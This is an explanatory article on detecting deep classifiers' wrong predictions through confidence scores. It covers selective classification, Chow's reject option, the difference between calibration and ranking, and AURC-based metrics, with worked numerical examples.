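# Failure Detection in Deep Classifiers: Why Accuracy and Trustworthiness Can Diverge

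## Accuracy, confidence and the rejection of doubtful predictions

Failure detection is the task of identifying a classifier's wrong predictions without knowing the right answers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to an animal species. Deep classifiers do this with many-layered neural networks, and they return an answer even for inputs they are likely to get wrong. A failure detector scores each answer and withholds those with low scores. Its success depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ widely in how many of their errors a user could catch.

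### What a deep classifier outputs

The last layer of a deep classifier produces one raw number for each class. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest one. A function named softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of a problem with $C$ classes into numbers that are positive and sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

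$p_k$ is usually read as the probability that the input belongs to class $k$. Suppose the logits for a photograph are 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog. Softmax gives cat 84%, fox 11% and dog 4%. If the cat logit rises to 5, the probability of cat rises to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to softmax's exponential function, because a small increase in a logit can change the output substantially. When they fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

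Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the chosen class is the right one. A failure is a prediction whose class is wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, express this as a label $f_i$, which equals 1 if the prediction for input $x_i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

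Whether an input is labelled a failure depends on the classifier as much as on the input. A second classifier run on the same photographs may misclassify different ones.

A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is right. The default choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the network gives its chosen class:

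$$g(x) = \max_k \, p_k$$

For the photograph above, the MSP is 0.84. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists other scores that need only the logits, such as the largest logit or the gap between the two highest probabilities. Using the MSP as the default has a theoretical justification. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities of the classes given the input, no other score would be better for deciding which predictions to keep. A trained network only estimates those probabilities, so the argument is a reason to try the MSP first but doesn't establish how well it will work on a particular network.

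### Threshold, coverage and selective risk

To turn scores into decisions, the user sets a threshold $t$. The system accepts a prediction if $g(x) \geq t$ and rejects it otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the output for a rejected input simply as "don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not,

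$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \geq t]$$

$$\text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \geq t]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \geq t]}$$

If the threshold is low enough to accept every prediction, coverage is 100% and selective risk equals the ordinary error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. As the threshold rises, coverage falls. Selective risk usually falls too, but this is not guaranteed.

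The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) show one in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* for ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At full coverage, the network is right on about 95% of the photographs. At 80% coverage, its selective risk is about 0.5%, so it is right on about 99.5% of the photographs it still classifies.

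*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. The user can set a maximum risk and look for the largest coverage within that limit, which suits a setting with a safety limit. Or the user can set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk at or above that coverage, which suits an office with a fixed number of human reviewers. Researchers often summarize the whole curve in one number, such as the area under it (AURC), but a user works at a single threshold, and when two curves cross, which one is better depends on the threshold.

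### Where a rejected prediction goes

Cattelan and Silva send rejected inputs to a human specialist or to whatever system handled such inputs before the classifier was introduced. They justify rejection with the case of a model that, even after long development, performs worse than its application requires. Without rejection, its owner must either deploy an underperforming model or deploy none. Rejection allows a partial deployment, in which the model handles the inputs where its confidence is high and the old procedure handles the rest.

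In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) name further benefits. Users may trust a system more if it avoids mistakes, and experts save time because they see only a small number of cases. How much time they save depends on the score, because each correct answer the system rejects takes up an expert's time without preventing an error.

Harm comes from silent failures, which are wrong predictions that the system accepts because their confidence is high enough. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a diagnostic model that classifies even difficult cases with high confidence when it should pass them to a doctor, so its wrong diagnoses go unflagged. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish two ways to reduce silent failures. Developers can prevent failures by making the classifier more accurate and more robust to changes in its inputs, and they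 can detect the remaining failures with a confidence score. Improving accuracy and robustness does not automatically improve detection.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons to reject a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the relation between input and class. The classes may overlap, so that identical-looking inputs belong to different classes, or the model may be too simple for the problem. More training data would not help in either case. Novelty rejection applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or conditions have changed since training. A threshold on the MSP has to handle both ambiguity and novelty, and the digit network's 91% confidence on random noise is a warning that such a threshold may miss novel inputs.

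### One ranking under several names

Different research communities have studied this problem as misclassification detection, failure prediction and selective classification. Cattelan and Silva treat the three as essentially the same problem, since each depends on ranking predictions by confidence, ideally with correct predictions above incorrect ones. Researchers usually evaluate misclassification detection by the ranking alone, but in selective classification they also reward a lower error rate before any predictions are rejected.

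When a classifier rejects predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold, only the order of the scores matters. If a developer squares every maximum softmax probability, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.64, but their order doesn't change. A suitably lower threshold then accepts the same predictions, and the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on this to defend using softmax outputs against critics who object to treating them as probabilities. Calibration is a separate matter and concerns whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

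Trustworthiness here means how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It doesn't include fairness, security or honesty, which the word often covers elsewhere. In *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) judge it by the errors that remain after the system has discarded its least certain predictions. They argue that, by this standard, a less accurate model can be more trustworthy.

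### From cheque readers to deep networks

The reject option is much older than deep learning. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits that paper with the first use of rejection in classification. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both the paper and Chow's 1970 sequel.

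Worn print and electrical noise could make one character look like another. Chow's machine had a channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. In effect, it computed the probability of each character given the signal and rejected the signal when the highest probability fell below a set level. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

Chow's 1970 paper quantified the tradeoff between avoiding errors and losing correct readings. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection, though the machine would have read some of them correctly. If the machine rejects every character whose highest probability is below 70%, characters right at that threshold have a 30% chance of being misread. Rejecting a hundred more of them removes about thirty errors and about seventy correct readings. As the threshold rises, each additional rejection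 prevents fewer errors, because the characters at the threshold are more likely to be right. Chow counted errors as a share of all characters, including rejected ones, whereas selective risk divides by the accepted ones only. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues for dividing by all cases when scoring modern classifiers.

Chow's proofs assume access to the true probabilities, which Chow derived from known statistics of the signal and the noise. Nobody has such statistics for photographs or film reviews, so whether a deep network's highest softmax output would rank predictions usefully was an empirical question. Galil and colleagues cite uses of that score from 1995 and 2000, but Hendrycks and Gimpel established it as the baseline for later methods.

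They split each test set into right and wrong predictions and measured the failure AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right prediction had a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The failure AUROC was 97% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 82% on film reviews. The mean MSP of the wrong predictions was nonetheless high, at 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. A user who read those figures as probabilities of being correct would have been badly misled, but right predictions tended to have even higher MSPs, so the score could still help separate them from wrong ones. Across the three image sets, the AUROC fell as the error rate rose from 1.7% to 5% to 20.7%. Because each figure comes from a different dataset,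 this trend does not show which of two classifiers for the same images will flag its errors better.

A year later, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the reject option to deep networks with a probabilistic guarantee on the risk. Given a trained network and a target risk, their method sorts a set of labelled examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the examples above the threshold and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk that allows for chance variation in the sample. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, which accepts more predictions; otherwise, it tries a higher one. The search takes 13 steps for about 5,000 examples. The final bound holds with a probability the user chooses, 99.9% in their experiments, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the examples.

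On CIFAR-10, the method started from a network with 93.5% accuracy. For a target risk of 1%, it kept 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. For a target of 2%, it kept 84.7%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, it guaranteed a 2% error at almost 60% coverage, where an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five. Monte Carlo dropout, an alternative to the MSP, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as doubt. The two scores gave nearly identical curves on the CIFAR sets. On ImageNet, with only the top answer counting, the error at 60% coverage was 10% with the MSP and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. The network and its accuracy were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from how the two scores ranked the predictions.

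### Two classifiers, P and Q

This example shows how ranking can matter more than accuracy. Classifiers P and Q each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. P makes one error, at position 3, so its accuracy is 90%. Q makes two errors, at positions 9 and 10, so its accuracy is 80%. Each row of the table gives the selective risk when the system accepts all predictions down to that row's position.

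| Position | Coverage | P's prediction | P's selective risk | Q's prediction | Q's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | **wrong** | 33.3% | right | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | right | 25% | right | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | right | 20% | right | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | right | 16.7% | right | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | right | 14.3% | right | 0% |
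| 8 | 80% | right | 12.5% | right | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | right | 11.1% | **wrong** | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | right | 10% | **wrong** | 20% |

At full coverage P is the better classifier, with an error rate of 10% against Q's 20%. At 90% coverage they tie. At 80% coverage each accepts eight predictions. One of P's is wrong, for a selective risk of 12.5%, while all of Q's are right, for a selective risk of zero. Rejection has increased P's risk because both rejected predictions were right and the wrong one was still accepted. To remove that error, a user of P would have to raise the threshold until only two predictions remained.

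Suppose a reviewer who never errs handles the inputs the system rejects at 80% coverage. With Q, the reviewer corrects two mistakes, and all ten final answers are right. With P, the reviewer confirms two answers that were already right, and the silent failure at position 3 goes uncorrected. If there is no reviewer and the system must answer every input automatically, P is the better choice.

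## Accuracy, ranking and calibration are three separate properties

Classifiers P and Q differed in how many errors they made and in how those errors ranked by confidence. Accuracy measures the number of errors, and ranking quality measures their position in the confidence order. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A classifier can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

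### Failure AUROC

The usual measure of ranking quality is the failure AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used to test the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Let $R$ be the set of right predictions and $W$ the set of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) > g(x_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = g(x_j)]\right)$$

Failure AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. P made nine right predictions and one wrong one, which gives nine pairs. Only the right predictions at positions 1 and 2 ranked above the wrong one at position 3, so P's failure AUROC is 2/9, or 22%. Q made eight right predictions and two wrong ones, which gives 16 pairs. The right prediction ranked higher in all of them, so Q's failure AUROC is 100%.

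Because the formula divides by the number of pairs, making more errors does not in itself lower the result, so Galil and colleagues use it to compare networks with different accuracies. They note that psychologists have long measured the same ability in people, under the name "resolution". Human failure AUROC is usually between 60% and 75%, while the networks Galil and colleagues tested on ImageNet ranged from 77% to 88%, though they call the comparison somewhat unfair.

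### Expected calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $t$, a share $t$ of the predictions with that confidence is right. A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with average confidence in each of $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$:

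$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in the bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Galil and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and three of those are right. The first bin has a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy and the second has none, so

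$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8 - 0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 5\%$$

The same ten predictions give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction for the failure AUROC. The right prediction has the higher score in 8 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower score in 3. Each tie counts as half, so the failure AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 62%. This classifier is therefore well calibrated but ranks its predictions only a little better than chance.

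### One accuracy, four confidence scores

Each row of the next table applies a different confidence score to the same 100 predictions from a classifier, 90 of which are right, so accuracy is 90% throughout.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 19% | 0% |

The score in the first row is perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, because any threshold accepts either every prediction or none. This can happen at any accuracy. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time can report 0.6 on every input. In the third row, a threshold of 0.25 removes every error, but a user who read the scores as probabilities would think nearly all the predictions were wrong.

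*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. It raises the best possible confidence score to the power of 1,000, which turns 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into 0.00004. Almost every score is now close to zero, which ruins calibration, but raising scores to a power does not change their order.

The three properties are independent, except that perfect calibration rules out a ranking worse than chance. If a score is perfectly calibrated, a higher score means a higher chance of being right, so the failure AUROC cannot fall below 50%. Such a score could not produce the last row of the table, but its ranking may still be no better than chance.

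### Models A and B

Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it assigns 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one.

With a threshold of 0.5, an investor using B acts only on the 40% of stocks where B reports 0.6, and makes no errors. A offers more opportunities to invest, but each carries a 5% risk of error. Raising the threshold can't filter out A's errors, because they have the same score as its correct predictions. Above 40% coverage, every additional prediction accepted from B is wrong. B's selective risk passes A's 5% at about 42% coverage, so A is the better model for an investor who needs to act on more stocks than that.

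| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | A |
| ECE | 0% | 40% | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Failure AUROC | 50% | 100% | B |
| Largest coverage with accuracy above 95% | 0% | 40% | B |

The Brier score is the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the true answer, and the negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving the true class a low probability. Both depend heavily on accuracy, as does AURC. Galil and colleagues give B an AURC of 0.12, but the definition yields 0.23. ECE doesn't show B's advantage for a different reason. B's predictions at 0.6 confidence are all right and those at 0.4 are all wrong, so confidence differs from accuracy by 40 points in each group. That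 gap raises B's ECE even though its confidence perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones.

B's calibration is also easy to fix. Replacing scores of 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 makes B perfectly calibrated without changing the order of its predictions. Replacing A's scores in this way can't improve its ranking, because any function of a constant score is still constant. To rank A's predictions, a developer would need other information about the inputs.

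Galil and colleagues give an example where ranking matters less than calibration, in which a weather forecaster must issue a forecast every day. Since the forecaster cannot reject any prediction, failure AUROC is of no use, and ECE or the Brier score suits the task better.

### Chow's condition

Chow's rejection rule follows from comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a rejection. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $y$. A classifier that always chooses the most probable class is wrong on input $x$ with probability $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, which lies between 0 and 1. Accepting the prediction is then the cheaper choice when

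$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \geq 1 - c$$

If the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities, the left-hand side is the MSP, and a threshold on the MSP is optimal. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system accepts predictions that have at least an 80% probability of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule does not require exact probabilities. For example, the system accepts a prediction whether its probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8.

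A user who fixes the coverage instead of a cost should also accept inputs in order of their chance of error, lowest first. Suppose a system accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects an equally common one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two reduces the expected number of errors and leaves coverage unchanged. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that accepting inputs in this order is optimal for minimising total cost, maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk for a minimum coverage. The result also holds for a classifier that doesn't always choose the most probable class, provided the score orders inputs by that classifier's own chance of error.

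Chow's condition that the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities is sufficient but not necessary, because only the order of the scores matters.

A calibrated score may not satisfy Chow's condition, because calibration concerns averages over all inputs with the same score, whereas Chow's condition applies to each input. Model A's constant score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated as long as A is right on 95% of stocks. That score would be the best possible if each prediction had a 95% chance of being right, but very poor if A were certain to be right on 95% of stocks and certain to be wrong on the rest.

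Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, express this difference with a decomposition. Let $S$ be the probabilities a classifier reports, $C$ the actual class frequencies among inputs with the same reported probabilities, $Q$ the true probabilities for the individual input and $Y$ the actual class. For a standard family of penalties $d$, which includes the log-loss used to train most classifiers,

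$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The calibration term is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier, but the grouping term remains if inputs with the same score have different true probabilities. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) addresses this by reranking predictions after calibration, since predictions with equal confidence may still differ in their risk of error.

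*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the optimal tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes several thresholds linked to the classes instead of one for all predictions.

### Errors that remain with perfect probabilities

Even a classifier that meets Chow's condition makes errors on accepted inputs if the classes overlap. Suppose the most probable class has a true probability of 0.95 for half of all inputs and 0.7 for the other half, and the classifier's confidence always equals that probability. Its accuracy is 82.5%, its ECE is zero, and no other score could rank its predictions better. If the system accepts only the first half, 5% of the accepted predictions are still wrong, because one in twenty of those inputs belongs to another class and nothing in the input distinguishes it from the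 rest.

This ideal classifier has a failure AUROC of only 72%. A failure AUROC well below 100% can therefore be due to the data rather than a poor confidence score, which makes failure AUROCs hard to compare across datasets.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, separate this source of error from others. They start with an imaginary ranking that places every right prediction above every wrong one. A classifier with accuracy $a$ and such a ranking makes no errors until coverage exceeds $a$. For a real classifier, they define the gap $\Delta(c)$ as the accuracy it loses at coverage $c$ compared with this ideal, and they bound it by

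$$\Delta(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}(c) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)$$

The first term is the unavoidable error from overlapping classes or unreliable labels. The second comes from a model that differs from the best possible classifier, and the third from accepting the wrong inputs. Measuring the gap on a finite test set adds a term for sampling error, and in practice there are also terms for imperfect training and changes in the data.

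In experiments, a network's accuracy at a given coverage was lower on photographs whose human labels were noisier. Better ranking cannot remove this loss of accuracy. Developers can reduce it only by changing the data, for example by collecting several labels for each photograph.

### Calibration methods tested on failure detection

Jiang, Kim and colleagues warned in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) that calibrated scores may still rank predictions unreliably. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested this on a range of popular calibration methods in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023). They trained four types of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting, and compared the methods with a baseline of ordinary training and the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

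Five of the methods change how the network learns:

- Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels.
- Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100% for the right class with a slightly lower one.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.
- CS-KD encourages similar outputs for examples of the same class.
- The L1 penalty discourages large logits.

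The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE of ResNet110, a network with 110 layers, from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. For DenseNet, a network with a different layout, the ECE fell from 2.96% to 1.39% with mixup and 1.36% with focal loss. The failure AUROC did not improve with them:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
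|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.8% | 92.9% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 91.2% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| CS-KD | 85.9% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| L1 penalty | 87.2% | 91.4% | 82.7% | 85.5% |

Every method scored below the baseline in all four columns, but by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered ResNet110's score by about nine points. Focal loss lowered it by less than a tenth of a point, far less than the variation between runs, so that result shows no benefit and no real harm. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet with ResNet-18.

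Whether mixup detects failures better than the baseline also depends on the threshold a user chooses. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 45.0% of wrong ones for the baseline and 41.2% for mixup. Mixup was, if anything, slightly better at this lenient threshold. Its lower failure AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where too many of its wrong predictions had scores among the highest.

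The 2024 journal version, which repeated the training under slightly different settings, also reports accuracy. With mixup, the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.9% to 96.7%, while its failure AUROC fell from 93.1% to 90.8%. For ResNet110, accuracy rose from 94.3% to 94.7% and failure AUROC fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. Mixup therefore improved ResNet110's accuracy and calibration but made its ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues also saw test accuracy continue to rise while failure AUROC fell in the last stages of a single ResNet110 training run.

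They attribute the losses to how the methods reduce overconfidence. Networks tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and a method can close that gap by lowering confidence on all predictions, including easy, correct ones that deserved a high score. With mixup and label smoothing, overall ECE improved but ECE on the correct predictions alone got worse. With label smoothing, the scores of correct and wrong predictions also overlapped more. ECE does not penalise this overlap. A group of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated if 80% of them are correct, whereas a good ranking would give the wrong ones lower scores.

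Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number after training, barely changed the ranking. On CIFAR-10, ResNet110's failure AUROC went from 90.8% to 89.2% with the number chosen on separate validation data, and to 90.9% with it chosen on the test set.

But calibration and ranking can improve together. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to find "flat minima", where small changes to the network's weights have little effect on its errors. They expected such networks to keep a wider margin between confident right answers and doubtful ones. Their method averages the weights over the course of training and trains the network to keep its errors low under the most harmful small change to the weights. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ResNet110's ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised its failure AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8%. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 15.71% to 3.41% and failure AUROC rose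 from 85.0% to 87.2%.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Rabanser and Papernot point out that many calibration methods applied after training cannot improve rejection, because they leave the order of the scores unchanged. Histogram binning can make rejection worse, because it replaces all scores within a range with one value. Predictions at 0.91 and 0.99 may both become 0.95, and the choice between them is then random. In their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap to the ideal ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change the order of the predictions.

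Rabanser and Papernot also describe multicalibration, a stronger form of calibration that does constrain ranking. It requires stated confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Model A would fail this test if its errors were concentrated among, say, mining stocks, since its accuracy there would be below its stated confidence of 95%. A second model trained to predict A's errors could learn to recognise mining stocks and would then rank A's predictions better than A's own score does. Rabanser and Papernot use this as a check. If no such second model can find a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, little ranking error is left to remove.

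Calibration and ranking are also separate in language models, where *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ECE and failure AUROC were generally only weakly correlated, and in some cases hardly at all. Among image classifiers, the relation depends on the type of network. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet networks and found that better calibration tended to go with better ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and failure AUROC (negative because a lower ECE means better calibration). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT networks, so XCiTs with better ranking usually had worse calibration.

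*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a closer connection in medicine. It examined MedFuse, a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions. For many conditions, rejecting the least confident predictions failed to improve performance on the rest. The results were worse for conditions where the model was poorly calibrated on patients who had the condition. The study attributes this to calibration, but a correlation across conditions does not establish the cause. It also measured how well the accepted predictions separated patients with and without a condition, which is not the failure AUROC.

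Calibration could still plausibly affect ranking when one class is rare. Suppose positive predictions with a score of 0.9 are right half the time, while negative predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 95% of the time. As a single threshold rises, it rejects the reliable negatives before the unreliable positives. Calibrating each class separately would reverse that order, but applying the same order-preserving correction to both classes would not.

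## How failure detection is scored, and what each score rewards

Researchers comparing methods must weigh accuracy against ranking quality, and most use a single score computed from the risk-coverage curve. These scores differ in how much an error counts at each position in the ranking, so which method comes out best can depend on the score used, even with the same predictions.

### AURC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Sort the $N$ predictions from most to least confident, and let $f_{(j)}$ be 1 if the prediction at position $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

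$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_{(j)}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the selective risk when the system accepts the first $k$ predictions. For classifier P, whose only error is at position 3, the ten selective risks add up to 1.429, so its AURC is 0.143. Q has errors at positions 9 and 10. Its selective risks are zero up to position 8, then 0.111 and 0.2, which gives an AURC of 0.031. Lower is better, so Q has the better score although it makes twice as many errors.

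The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) falls when a classifier makes fewer errors or ranks its errors lower in confidence relative to its correct predictions. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main score for failure detection because it combines accuracy and confidence ranking in one number and works with any confidence score.

Two research groups can get different AURCs from the same predictions if their programs handle ties in confidence differently. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published program ordered tied predictions arbitrarily, which added noise when many predictions had a confidence of exactly 1. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that any threshold could reach, which favored confidence scores with many ties at the highest confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of image classifiers, avoids the first problem by averaging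 over all orders of the tied predictions.

AURC also depends on the range of coverages it is computed over. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result about language models solving 300 problems with 63% accuracy. The original work did not give this range, so the replication computed AURC both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. A perfect ranking of those problems would score about 0.08 over the full curve and about 0.01 over the shorter range.

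### Excess AURC

An AURC is hard to interpret without knowing the classifier's accuracy. Random confidence scores give a classifier with a 5% error rate an AURC of 0.05, which is also the best possible value for a classifier with a 30% error rate.

The best possible value follows from the error rate $r$. With a perfect ranking, selective risk is zero until coverage reaches $1-r$. Every prediction accepted after that is wrong, so the selective risk at coverage $c$ is $1-(1-r)/c$. The area under this curve is

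$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Excess AURC is the difference between the measured AURC and this minimum:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*$$

Ao and colleagues show the same division for an ImageNet network with 84% accuracy. The unavoidable area begins at 84% coverage, where they also compute their Trust Index.

P's AURC would be at its minimum, 0.010, if its error were at position 10, so P's excess AURC is 0.143 − 0.010 = 0.133. Q's order is already perfect, so its excess AURC is zero.

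Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced excess AURC in 2018 to separate ranking quality from accuracy. It does so only when the ranking is perfect. If the confidence scores are random, the expected selective risk is $r$ at every coverage, so the AURC is $r$ and

$$\text{excess AURC of random scores} = r - \text{AURC}^* = -(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Excess AURC depends on a classifier's error rate as well as on how well it ranks its predictions. A classifier that cannot rank its predictions has an excess AURC of 0.095 at a 10% error rate and 0.250 at 30%. Galil and colleagues compared two models that give every prediction the same confidence, and calculated an excess AURC of 0.178 for the one with 20% errors and 0.318 for the one with 80%.

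### Normalised AURC

Cattelan and Silva correct this by dividing excess AURC by the value that random scores would get:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{r - \text{AURC}^*}$$

A perfect ranking now scores 0 and a random one scores 1, regardless of accuracy. Q scores 0. P scores 0.133/(0.100 − 0.010) = 1.48, which is above 1 because its ranking is worse than random. Using the maximum softmax probability (MSP), Cattelan and Silva measured 0.18 for VGG16, an older ImageNet network, and 0.44 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, a more accurate one.

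Normalising fixes the two ends of the scale, but values in between can still depend somewhat on accuracy. Suppose a classifier ranks half of its errors below every correct prediction and scatters the other half at random among the correct ones. Its failure AUROC is 75% at any error rate. The last two columns of the table are for this half-sorted ranking.

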